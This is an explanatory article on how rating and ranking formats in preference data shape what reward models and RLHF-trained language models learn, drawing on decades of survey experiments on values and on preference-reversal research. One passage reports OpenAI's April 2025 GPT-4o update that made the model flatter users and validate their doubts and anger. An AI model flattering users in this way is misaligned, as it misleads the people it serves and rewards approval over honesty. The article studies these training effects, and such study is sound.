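# Rating and ranking formats in preference data, and which human values each captures

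## Ratings, rankings and how they train a model

Preference data records which outputs of an AI system people judge to be better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert describes it in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as a substitute for that formula. The people who supply the judgments are called annotators, though in some datasets an AI model takes this role.

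Annotators mostly either rate one response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, or compare two responses and choose the better one. The same annotator can favor one response when rating and the other when comparing, so the two formats can collect different information.

### One annotator, two records

Suppose a user tells a language model that a landlord is refusing to return a deposit, and the model writes three responses. Response A explains the legal steps correctly in a flat tone. Response B is warm and accurate but omits the written demand the tenant should send first. Response C confidently gives a wrong deadline. An annotator scores each response on its own, and on another day picks the better one in each pair.

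| Question | What the dataset stores |
|---|---|
| How good is this response, from 1 to 7? | A = 6, B = 5, C = 2 |
| Which of these two is better? | B over A, A over C, B over C |

The scores show that C is poor and that A and B are both good. The comparisons show only an order, which would be the same if all three responses were dreadful. The scores and comparisons also give different winners, which psychologists call a preference reversal. In *Position*, a paper on whether annotators' answers reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) trace it to Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 work, in which people chose one option directly but gave the other a higher number.

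Either record can train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. With ratings, training adjusts the model until its numbers are close to the annotators' scores, so A should end up near 6. Comparisons supply no target number, so training pushes the preferred response's number above the other's. A wider gap means a more confident prediction that a person would choose the higher-scoring response. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces this link between gaps and choices to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

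The reward model then rates responses in place of the annotator. In the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the language model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates it so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If many annotators leaned towards B when comparing, a model trained on their comparisons would tend to favour warmth over completeness, while one trained on their scores would tend to favour completeness. Direct preference optimisation, which *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes as a standard tool alongside RLHF, adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

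### What laboratories use now

Models are now trained on judgments from AI judges as well as humans, and on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a response should meet. *JudgmentBench* names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers no program can check. Some researchers use rubrics to generate artificial preference data. Others use preference data to train a model that writes rubrics, so a bias in how people compare responses can also affect the rubrics.

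Anthropic still pays people to choose between responses. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes workers hired through data platforms to do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". According to the card, the later stages of training aim to make the models' behaviour match the values in a written constitution.

NVIDIA publishes much of its training data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 human-annotated samples covering science, coding and several languages, and trained reward models on them. The AI judge that NVIDIA used in training its Nemotron 3 Ultra model combines rating, ranking and a form of rubric. It takes a conversation and two candidate responses, gives each response its own helpfulness score, and adds a "ranking score" for the two. It can also apply principles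 that a user writes for it.

Other documents give less detail. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists data that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate", which could cover any format. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, AI-generated data and material made with experienced professionals, but does not mention preference judgments. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's criteria for chat include creativity, coherence and instruction following, while DeepSeek-V4 uses an AI judge for tasks that are hard to verify. The survey notes that developers often document these practices only in part. Outsiders can establish that some leading laboratories still use human preference data,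 but probably not how much of a model's final behaviour it accounts for.

### The formats

Five formats cover most of what annotators do.

| Format | What the annotator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating | Scores one response on a fixed scale | A = 6 |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two, sometimes with a tie option | B over A |
| Graded comparison | Picks the better of two and states by how much | B slightly better than A |
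| Full ranking | Orders a set from best to worst | B, A, C |
| Best and worst choice | Picks only the top and bottom of a set | B best, C worst |

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is a single rating on a two-point scale. Some AI papers use the word "ranking" loosely, applying it to a single comparison. NVIDIA's "ranking score", for example, covers two responses, so it is a comparison as the table defines it.

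The formats differ in how much information each answer gives. A full ranking of five responses gives the order within all ten pairs. Choosing only the best and worst of the five gives the order within seven pairs and leaves the middle three unordered. A graded comparison, unlike a plain one, also records how much better one response is than the other, but not how good either is, since B can be "much better" than A when both are bad.

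Full rankings also produce what psychologists call ipsative data, meaning scores that add up to the same total for each person. Anyone who ranks three responses assigns a 1, a 2 and a 3, for a total of six, whether they like all three or dislike them all. The ranks therefore show each annotator's relative priorities, but not whether one annotator thinks better of the whole set than another does.

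### How people arrive at an answer

*Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999), a review of decades of work on how people answer questions like these, describes four steps that a careful respondent goes through. First, the respondent interprets the question, deciding for example whether "better" means more accurate or more useful to a worried tenant. Second, they recall relevant information, which here includes what the annotator knows about deposits and what each response contained. Third, they combine this information into one judgment, weighing B's missing step against its kinder tone. Fourth, they report that judgment by choosing one of the available answers. A rating makes this last step harder in one respect, because the annotator has to decide what a 5 stands for.

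These steps take effort, so people often satisfice, a term Krosnick borrows from Herbert Simon for giving an answer that is merely good enough. Weak satisficing means going through all four steps carelessly, while strong satisficing means skipping recall and judgment and picking an answer that looks reasonable. Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as the person's ability and motivation fall. An annotator without legal training who is judging legal advice at the end of a long shift probably meets all three conditions.

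Satisficing takes different forms in ratings and rankings. A person giving a series of ratings can pick one reasonable point on the scale and use it for every item. This is called non-differentiation, and Krosnick gives the example of someone who rates equality, freedom and happiness all as very important. A ranking without ties prevents this, but the same person can still avoid effort by putting the items in a random order. Analysts can look for rows of identical scores, although some annotators mean them sincerely, but a single random choice between A and B looks like any other choice.

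Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It can bias any annotation form that asks people whether they agree that "this response is honest". According to Krosnick, most people start by looking for reasons to agree, and those who are tired or unmotivated stop before they reach the reasons against. Others agree because it seems polite. The tendency is partly a lasting habit. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, a person's consistency is about 0.75 over one month and 0.35 over four years.

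Acquiescence is one example of a response style, a person's habit of using a scale in a certain way whatever they are judging. Another is a reluctance to use the ends of the scale. If one annotator never gives a 7 and another gives it freely, their scores can differ even when they think equally well of a response.

Carelessness and habit both distort an opinion that the person holds or could form, but people also answer questions on which they have no view. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues summarise the classic evidence from Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly from one time to another, as if many were answering at random. Several of the studies in Krosnick's review found that people will even offer opinions about things that do not exist.

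Offering a "no opinion" option reduces the number of opinions people give about fictitious things, but Krosnick found that it does not make the remaining data more reliable. Many people who choose it do have views, and when interviewers ask them to answer anyway, their answers are valid and predictive. Some choose it because they are torn, others because the question confuses them or because it saves work. People may well choose a "can't decide" option in an annotation tool for the same mix of reasons.

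A constructed preference lies between a settled opinion and no opinion. The person forms it while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of the equivalent 10% mortality rate. Such answers still carry information. If an annotator picks A over B in three contexts out of four, a modeller can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A. The variation becomes a problem when it follows something the model should not learn, such as the wording of the instructions or the order of the responses.

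### From preferences to values

An annotator who chooses B over A expresses a preference between two texts. A value, such as honesty or kindness, is a standard that a person applies across many situations, and a single choice doesn't reveal which standard the annotator applied, even if the choice is careful and stable. The annotator may have picked B because it was warmer, shorter or laid out more readably. RLHF Book makes the same point about reward models, which compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one number, along with the annotator's culture and the interface design.

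Annotators' values have to be inferred from patterns across many comparisons. Suppose that in each of a hundred pairs, one response admits uncertainty and the other bluffs. If annotators mostly choose the candid response, whether it is longer, shorter, colder or less polished than the other, then honesty is a reasonable explanation. If their preference disappears whenever the candid response is shorter, the data reflects a preference for length. If the candid response is always the longer one, collecting more pairs of the same kind will not show which quality annotators prefer.

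In April 2025, OpenAI encountered a gap between preferences and values when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery. The feedback had helped to reward behaviour that OpenAI's own published guidelines discouraged. Before launch, OpenAI had tested the model with a small number of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage. Those users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days. The episode doesn't suggest that switching from ratings to comparisons would have been enough to prevent the problem, since the tests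 before launch used both.

### Considered judgments

If the purpose of collecting judgments is to learn what people value, the useful answers are considered judgments, meaning those a person would still give after understanding the question, attending to it and weighing the reasons. A considered judgment can be formed in response to the question. Someone who thinks through an unfamiliar dilemma forms a new preference, and may still endorse it later.

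Researchers can't directly observe what a person would say after reflection, so they look for signs of it. Ghafouri and colleagues name four signs of what they call genuine preferences, which also apply here. First, the answer is stable over time, which researchers check by asking the same person again later and measuring how often the answers match (test-retest agreement). Second, it stays the same when the question is reworded. Third, it fits the person's related views, so an annotator who rewards candour in medical answers should tend to reward it in legal ones. Fourth, it predicts behaviour, such as which response the person would follow if their own deposit were at stake. Researchers can measure how often annotators' answers fail these checks, and the rates are not small.

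An answer can show some of these signs without being considered. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, is fairly stable over a month, so it can produce the same answer when a question is repeated. Annotators can also answer consistently while interpreting a label differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to a second and actionable to a third. A reward model trained on all three annotators' answers would treat these different interpretations as disagreement about what is good. Detecting this problem requires more than repeating the question. Someone has to ask the annotators what they took the word to mean, or test statistically whether the question works the same way in different groups.

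## What survey experiments on values found

Social scientists debated ratings and rankings decades before anyone trained a language model. Many of them wanted to measure values directly, by asking people how much honesty, obedience or good pay mattered to them. They tried both formats on the same lists of values, so their experiments provide direct evidence on whether the two formats capture the same values.

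### Two definitions of a value

The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn described values as "conceptions of the desirable". A person can find many things desirable at once, so this definition suits ratings, which let people score each value separately and give high marks to all of them. The psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as a lasting belief that one way of behaving or living is preferable to its opposite. This definition includes preference, so a researcher who accepts it will ask people to rank values. Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016) link the choice of format to these two definitions in *Two of a kind*. They think most researchers side with Rokeach in theory but use ratings in practice because ratings are easier to analyse.

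Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, explains the reasoning behind Rokeach's preference for rankings. People hold many values at once and act on whichever they consider more important, so the order of someone's values should matter more than their feelings about any one of them. If a parent rates curiosity and obedience as both extremely important, the ratings don't show which should come first when a child keeps asking why it has to go to bed. Jacoby also sees a risk in rankings, because someone who feels torn between two values, or doesn't care about the difference, will still produce an order.

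Each definition matches something that developers want to learn from annotators. When a user asks for reassurance that the facts don't support, a model has to put either honesty or comfort first, so developers need to know which one annotators prioritize. On most prompts, a response can be both honest and kind, and developers would want to know whether annotators consider both essential.

By 1980 several researchers had compared the formats using Rokeach's own lists of values. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, which reports a 1980 experiment, summarises their results. Ratings and rankings gave much the same order of values when averaged over a group. Individuals' orders matched less well, mainly because ratings allow ties. Rankings were slightly more consistent when people answered again, while ratings were somewhat better at predicting other things about a person. Hardly anyone had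 examined whether the values were related to one another in the same way under both formats, and the 1980 experiment found its largest differences in those relationships.

### Thirteen qualities in a child

The General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, included the experiment in its 1980 interviews. Alwin and Krosnick (1985) published the results in *The measurement of values in surveys*. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have, including honesty, good manners, obedience, cleanliness, self-control, good judgement and an interest in how and why things happen. The list was adapted from the sociologist Melvin Kohn's work.

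Respondents each received one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. In two versions, they ranked the qualities. These two differed only in whether the list referred to "he" or "a child", which made almost no difference to the answers. In the third, respondents rated each quality on a five-point scale from "extremely important" to "not at all important".

People who received a ranking version chose the three most desirable of 13 qualities, then the best of those three, then the three least important, and then the least important of all. The researchers gave the top choice 5 points, the other two favourites 4 each, the seven unmentioned qualities 3 each, the next two 2 each, and the least important 1. Everyone's points therefore add up to 39, so the data are ipsative, meaning they show only a person's relative priorities.

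The main analysis covered parents, of whom 655 had ranked the qualities and 318 had rated them. Some of their answers were as follows.

| Quality | Rankers who put it in their top three | Raters who called it extremely important |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Good sense and judgement | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| Obeys parents | 31.6% | 44.7% |
| Self-control | 13.7% | 35.5% |
| Neat and clean | 6.4% | 24.8% |
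| Acts like a boy, or like a girl | 3.4% | 24.8% |

The average ranking and the average rating put the 13 qualities in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.966, where 1 would mean identical orders. Either format would have shown what American parents valued most. The ratings also show how important people considered each quality, which the rankings leave out. A quarter of raters thought cleanliness extremely important, and the average rater gave the top mark to between four and five qualities, whereas a ranker could name only three favourites.

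The formats gave different results when the researchers looked at which answers went together. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits, or factors, that could explain the correlations among people's answers to many questions. Kohn's earlier research, which used rankings, had found a contrast between parents who valued self-direction, such as curiosity and good judgement, and parents who valued conformity, such as obedience and good manners. The 1980 rankings reproduced that contrast as a single dimension with self-direction at one end and conformity at the other. The ratings produced two separate factors with a correlation of 0.678, so parents who rated self-direction highly tended to rate conformity highly too.

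Part of this disagreement comes from arithmetic. When everyone's points have the same total, giving more to one quality means giving less to others. If 13 such scores have equal variance, the average correlation between pairs must be −1/12, whatever people value. A one-factor model of ranked data must also have loadings (the numbers that place each quality along the dimension) that sum to zero, so some qualities must land at each end. Obedience, manners and cleanliness grouped together at one end, and judgement, responsibility and curiosity at the other. The format doesn't determine which qualities group together, so these groupings are evidence about what parents value, but it does partly produce the opposition between the two groups.

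Ratings have a distortion that pushes the other way. Suppose a parent's score for a quality is the sum of a general tendency to give high or low marks, *b*, and the parent's specific feeling about that quality, *v*. If the two are independent, the covariance between the scores for qualities *j* and *k* is

Var(*b*) + Cov(*v<sub>j</sub>*, *v<sub>k</sub>*).

The first term is always positive, so if parents differ enough in how generously they rate, every pair of qualities will correlate positively, even pairs that parents trade off against each other. All 13 ratings did correlate positively. The report calls this differential bias, and it is the same response style problem described in the previous section.

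To compare the formats fairly, the researchers took the difference between the two rating factors, which largely cancels any tendency a parent had to rate everything highly. They then used education, occupation, income, race and religion to predict each parent's position between self-direction and conformity. These background variables explained 44% of the variation when parents had ranked and 27% when they had rated. Education was the strongest predictor in both cases. In the ratings, Protestants and Catholics appeared to value self-direction more than other people, the reverse of earlier findings, but neither difference was statistically significant.

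The rankings did better on this test, but the test favoured them, because earlier research had used only rankings to establish the link between parents' backgrounds and this dimension, and the 1980 analysis measured how well ratings could reproduce it. The single-dimension model of the rankings scored 0.66 on an index of fit that runs from 0 to 1, which the report calls "not a very good fit". The report concludes that it would be hard to justify replacing rankings with ratings for this contrast, and warns against generalising to other values.

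### The satisficing explanation

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, reanalyzed the ratings, this time including all 468 adults who gave them, with or without children. They argued that many raters had satisficed, because every quality on the card is attractive and it was easy to call them all very or extremely important. Of the 468, 9.8% gave all 13 qualities the same mark, and 42% gave the same mark to at least nine.

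If this was satisficing, it should have been more common among people who found the task difficult, and it was. The average variance of a person's 13 ratings rose steadily with schooling, from 0.32 among people who hadn't finished high school to 0.63 among college graduates. Krosnick and Alwin also expected parents to take more trouble than other people, since the question concerned them more closely. But parents didn't differentiate more, and on a second measure they scored slightly lower than non-parents, 0.43 against 0.48. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that being a parent may be too crude a measure of how much someone cares about the topic. Another possibility is that bringing up a child leads people to think most of these qualities matter.

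Their main test was to remove the people who differentiated least and see whether the remaining ratings looked more like rankings. They used a model with one factor for self-direction, one for conformity, and a third, called a method factor, on which all 13 qualities had equal weight. The method factor represents a person's general tendency to rate high or low. Even before they removed anyone, the correlation between self-direction and conformity fell from 0.678 in the earlier two-factor analysis of parents to −0.12 in the new model, with non-parents included. Most of that change probably comes from the method factor, since it absorbs the tendency to rate high or low that had made everything correlate positively.

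Krosnick and Alwin then dropped people in stages.

| Raters removed | Correlation between self-direction and conformity |
|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.12 |
| Those who gave all 13 qualities the same mark | −0.12 |
| Those who gave 12 or more the same mark | −0.23 |
| 11 or more | −0.27 |
| 10 or more | −0.35 |
| 9 or more | −0.43 |
| 8 or more | −0.47 |

The link between education and self-direction also grew stronger, from 0.15 to 0.35 in absolute value, which again brought the ratings closer to the rankings. The printed signs of these education figures are the opposite of what the report's discussion implies, since it describes educated people as favouring self-direction and less educated people as favouring conformity. The mismatch would disappear if the data file had used 1 for "extremely important" and 5 for "not at all", and this reversal would not change the correlations in the table.

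In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin (1988) tested whether the relationships between values stay the same when the question format changes. They concluded that the relationships had seemed to change because some raters avoided hard choices, and that ranking may therefore be the better way to measure values.

The second row of the table doesn't fit this conclusion well. The 9.8% who gave every quality the same mark had most clearly declined to choose, yet removing them changed the correlation by only 0.002, probably because the method factor had already accounted for them. The correlation changed more when Krosnick and Alwin removed people who had made some distinctions between the qualities, and by the last row they had discarded more than 42% of the sample.

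### Sincere ties

Krosnick and Alwin concede that equal ratings can reflect what a person really thinks, and that they can only speculate about how often this happens. A parent may believe that it is equally important for a child to be honest, responsible and considerate. Survey researchers often treat identical answers as a sign of carelessness and delete the people who give them. *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining* (Reuning and Plutzer, 2020) describes this practice as resting on a logical fallacy, since satisficing is only one possible cause of identical answers. In many common survey formats, improving the questions can even increase the number of identical answers, because someone who holds several values equally may give them scattered scores if the wording is confusing but will give them equal scores if it is clear.

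Removing people who give equal ratings can also create the negative correlation that it seems to uncover. Suppose four parents carefully rate self-direction and conformity from 1 to 5. The first gives both a 5, and the second gives both a 3. The third gives self-direction a 5 and conformity a 3, and the fourth does the reverse. The correlation between the two values is zero across all four parents, but it becomes −1 when the two who gave equal ratings are removed, even though neither of them satisficed.

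The same thing happens in larger samples, because the covariance of two scores is a quarter of the gap between the variance of their sum and the variance of their difference:

Cov(*S*, *C*) = ¼ [Var(*S* + *C*) − Var(*S* − *C*)].

Filtering for people whose scores for *S* and *C* are far apart raises the variance of the difference between the scores, so their covariance falls unless the variance of their sum rises by as much. The people who remain treat the two values as alternatives, as a ranking makes everyone do.

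Krosnick and Alwin checked for one statistical artefact. Correlations can grow merely because the scores on each value have become more spread out, so they compared the variances before and after removing people and found no change. This check doesn't rule out the selection effect, because the variance of each value also stays the same in the example with four parents.

The removal test therefore can't distinguish satisficers from people with sincere ties. The link with education still gives the satisficing account some support, and carelessness probably explains some of the equal ratings. But a developer who cleans a dataset by deleting annotators with many equal scores will lose sincere annotators along with careless ones, and the remaining data will exaggerate how much people see the qualities as conflicting.

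A better test is whether the ratings of people who differentiate little predict anything else about them. If these people were satisficing, their ratings should predict their other opinions poorly, and making them rank should help. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) ran such a test in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*. The same participants ranked and rated 42 values, gave their attitudes to 30 controversial issues, and judged how ethically acceptable 74 behaviours were. The researchers then compared the two formats on 36 associations. Eighteen were between a value and an attitude that they had predicted would be related, and the other 18 were between the value people placed on honesty and their judgements of dishonest behaviours.

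Overall, the ratings predicted people's attitudes and judgements better than the rankings did. Maio and colleagues divided the participants into three equal groups by how many values they had rated differently from one another. Ratings tended to do better than rankings in the groups that differentiated little or moderately. The satisficing account implies the opposite, because these people's ratings should contain the least information. A more natural reading is that many of them had no clear order among their values, and having to invent one added noise.

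Rankings probably did worse in Maio and colleagues' study partly because the list was long. Few people can have a considered view on whether a value belongs in 23rd or 24th place, whereas the 1980 survey asked only for favourites and least favourites from a list of 13. The two studies also measured success differently. The 1980 study measured how well a parent's background predicted where they stood between two opposed sets of values, while Maio and colleagues looked at opinions on particular issues. An opinion about lying may depend mainly on how much a person cares about honesty, regardless of their other values, but a ranking shows only whether they care about honesty more or less than those other values. This could explain why each format did better in one of the studies, although neither study tested the explanation.

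### Asking the same people twice

In the 1980 experiment each person used only one format, so it couldn't show how a given rater would have ranked the same items. Some later studies gave the same people both tasks in one questionnaire, where the first task can influence the second. Moors and colleagues avoided both problems with a Dutch internet panel drawn from a random sample of households. In the summer of 2012 panel members either rated or ranked 17 aspects of a job, and at least two months later they either repeated that task or switched to the other. In total, 5,492 people answered both times. The groups that repeated a format provide a benchmark for the groups that switched, because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice.

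The rating scale ran from 1, "very unimportant", to 5, "very important". People again gave only a partial ranking, picking the most important aspect, then the next two, then the least important. The list included both intrinsic values, which concern the work itself, such as an interesting job or the chance to use initiative, and extrinsic ones, such as good pay, good hours and job security.

The researchers used latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar priorities rather than for dimensions. For rankings, their model gives each job aspect a score *u* within each group, which is higher the more the group prefers that aspect. The chance that a person in the group picks aspect *a* first is exp(*u<sub>a</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*u*) over everything on the list. The second choice follows the same rule with the first choice removed. When only two options remain,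 this is the Bradley-Terry model that developers use to train reward models on comparisons.

For ratings, the model compares the odds of a person giving one mark rather than the mark just below it:

log [P(mark *m*) / P(mark *m* − 1)] = *α<sub>m</sub>* + *λF<sub>i</sub>* + *β<sub>cj</sub>*.

The first term is how common each mark is in general, the second is how generous person *i* is with marks overall, and the third is how far group *c* places job aspect *j* above or below the rest. Separating out a person's generosity leaves only relative priorities, which can then be compared with a ranking.

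The rankings sorted people into three groups and the ratings into four, in the following proportions.

| Group | Ranking, first time | Ranking, second time | Rating, first time | Rating, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 40.2% | 30.6% | about 27% | 22.5% |
| Extrinsic | 40.9% | 44.3% | 31.0% | 38.6% |
| Social (rankings only) | 18.9% | 25.1% | – | – |
| People-oriented (ratings only) | – | – | 28.8% | 28.5% |
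| Non-differentiating (ratings only) | – | – | 13.3% | 10.3% |

The article prints the first intrinsic rating group as 16.1%, but the column then adds up to only 89%. The group is 26% to 27% in the article's cross-tabulations.

The intrinsic and extrinsic groups each looked much the same in both formats, with one clear exception. Good pay came first for extrinsic people when they ranked, slightly ahead of pleasant colleagues, but several other aspects scored as high or higher when they rated. Moors and colleagues suggest, though they had no way to check, that people feel free to put pay among their top three because everyone works for a living, but are more reluctant to score it above everything else.

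The next table shows how often people landed in the same group on both occasions, as a share of everyone who received that sequence.

| Sequence | People | Intrinsic both times | Extrinsic both times | Switched between intrinsic and extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked, then ranked | 1,675 | 31.5% | 36.8% | 5.8% |
| Rated, then rated | 1,678 | 16.6% | 24.2% | 1.3% |
| Rated, then ranked | 1,104 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
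| Ranked, then rated | 1,035 | 19.1% | 26.2% | 3.9% |

Across all groups, 86% of people who ranked twice stayed in the same group, compared with 63% of those who rated twice. Some of that gap arises because the ratings sorted people into four groups and the rankings into only three. The percentages also come from a model that corrects for errors in assigning people to groups, so the raw answers would probably match less often.

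For people who clearly leaned towards the content of a job (the intrinsic group) or its rewards (the extrinsic group) in their first ratings, a ranking agreed with those ratings about as well as a second set of ratings did. Among those who rated again, 71% stayed in the same group, as did 71% of those who ranked instead. Chance alone would produce slightly more matches with ranking, because there were fewer groups.

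The other groups didn't match across the two formats. People who were in the social group when they ranked were most often in the extrinsic group when they rated. Among respondents who did the ranking task first, members of the social group landed in the people-oriented rating group less often than chance would predict, despite the similar labels. Depending on the format, either about a fifth to a quarter of Dutch adults or over a quarter appeared to put social values first at work, and the two formats mostly identified different people.

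Moors and colleagues conclude that ratings and rankings are more alike than researchers had assumed. Their evidence is good for the main contrast, but the result depends on first removing each person's overall level of marks. They point out that this level isn't necessarily a bias, since someone who thinks work is a central part of life has good reason to rate many aspects of a job highly. Ratings therefore contain much of the information in a ranking, which a well-chosen model can recover, plus an overall level that no model could recover from a ranking. That level is part of what a person values, in Kluckhohn's sense of the word.

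Moors and colleagues also examined how non-differentiators responded when they had to rank. Among people who rated first, the 13.1% in the non-differentiating group later spread across the three ranking groups in almost the same proportions as everyone else. The researchers infer that making these people choose doesn't bias the results. The data from people who ranked first support this inference less well, because those who later rated as non-differentiators had fallen into the intrinsic ranking group only about half as often as expected from their numbers.

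Even a perfectly proportional spread would not show whether non-differentiators had the same mix of priorities as other people or picked from the list more or less arbitrarily, because either could leave the group totals unchanged. The difference matters for a reward model because it learns from each judgement separately, including the arbitrary ones. Non-differentiation also wasn't a fixed trait. Fewer than half of the people in that group the first time they rated were in it two months later, and a third had moved to the intrinsic group.

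A format that records how strongly people prefer one value to another might avoid forcing a firm order on those who barely have one. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) tested such a format in a survey experiment on values connected to liberal democracy. Scaled comparisons took longer than ratings but were more reliable and had higher construct validity, meaning that their relationships with other measures were closer to what theory predicts. The paper suggests using them when people like nearly everything on a list, which is when sincere ties are most common. The study was exploratory and compared scaled comparisons only with ratings, not with rankings.

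## Why scoring and comparing can favour different qualities

Satisficing and sincere ties both involve people who barely distinguish between the items they judge, but people who pay attention and have clear preferences also reverse those preferences when the question changes. Psychologists have studied these reversals for more than fifty years, mostly with bets, job candidates and consumer goods. Their experiments suggest that people weigh an item's qualities differently depending on the question, so ratings and comparisons can disagree even when annotators are careful.

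### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets with roughly equal average winnings. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was riskier, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and priced each one.

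If choices and prices both come from one preference, the bet a person chooses should also get the higher price. In the first experiment, 173 students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these, 127 (73%) later put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer in all three experiments.

| Experiment | Students | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
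|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 42.5% of pairs | 3.1% of pairs |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit these results with a model in which each student had one true preference and sometimes made a mistake when choosing or pricing, but no error rates could reproduce the pattern. Indifference doesn't explain it either. In the first experiment, students who chose a safe bet rated the strength of that choice at 3.10 out of 4 on average when they later reversed, and 3.06 when they didn't. Non-differentiation, which here means giving both bets the same price, also fails as an explanation because it would produce a tie.

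Carelessness was especially unlikely in the third experiment. The experimenter worked with each student individually, asked for "careful and considered judgments", and went through the choices and prices three times, reminding students of their earlier answers before the final round. The students then played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once.

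Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually too little, for the odds and the possible loss, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the difference in prizes had almost no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). The difference in possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. In 1990 Slovic, Griffin and Tversky generalised the idea into a compatibility principle, under which an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer.

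Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 1971 result as a reversal between choosing and rating on a numerical scale, but the students gave sums of money rather than ratings. In earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depended mainly on the odds, as choices did. These experiments therefore show that the question asked can change what counts in a careful answer, but not that scores from 1 to 7 will disagree with comparisons.

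The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino and found reversals both for bets that win money on average and for bets that lose it.

### The most important quality

When people choose between options, they give extra weight to the quality they consider most important, which psychologists call the prominence effect. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) demonstrated this with two candidates for a production engineer job, where technical skill presumably matters most.

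| Candidate | Technical score | Human relations score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 76 |
| B | 78 | 91 |

About two-thirds of the people asked to choose between the candidates picked A. Other people did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing number to make the candidates equally attractive. For example, someone who fills in 85 for B's human relations score thinks a B with 85 would be as good as A, so they should prefer the real B, who has 91. Only about a third of the matching answers implied a preference for A.

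A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose people add the two scores together, giving technical skill a weight of *w* and human relations a weight of 1 − *w*. A leads by 8 points on the first and trails by 15 on the second, so A wins when

8*w* > 15(1 − *w*), or *w* > 0.65.

A person whose *w* is 0.7 when choosing and 0.6 when matching will prefer A in one task and B in the other. Choosing may produce a higher *w* because people can easily decide by picking the candidate that is better on the most important quality, whereas matching makes them work out how many points of one quality are worth a point of the other. Everyone saw both candidates, so this reversal can't come from seeing one option at a time.

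Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, tested formats closer to those used by annotators of AI responses, who don't do matching tasks. People most often favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute when they chose between options or said how strongly they preferred one. They did so least often when they matched values or gave equivalents in money, and rating scales came in between. A graded comparison, such as "A is slightly better than B", should therefore favour the most important quality about as much as a plain comparison does, and a rating should favour it somewhat less. The difference between ratings and comparisons is probably smaller than the one Tversky and colleagues found between choice and matching.

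Later work has also found the effect. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) found that people mostly chose the treatment that was better for health over the cheaper one, even when their earlier answers implied the two were equally good.

The explanation is more contested. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) reported data on risky options that didn't fit the weighting model, and argued that people combine information by different rules when rating than when pricing. For example, someone might add an option's merits in one task and multiply them in the other. If people do change rules, a developer couldn't convert answers from one format into the other just by adjusting the weight on each quality.

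### Seeing one option or two

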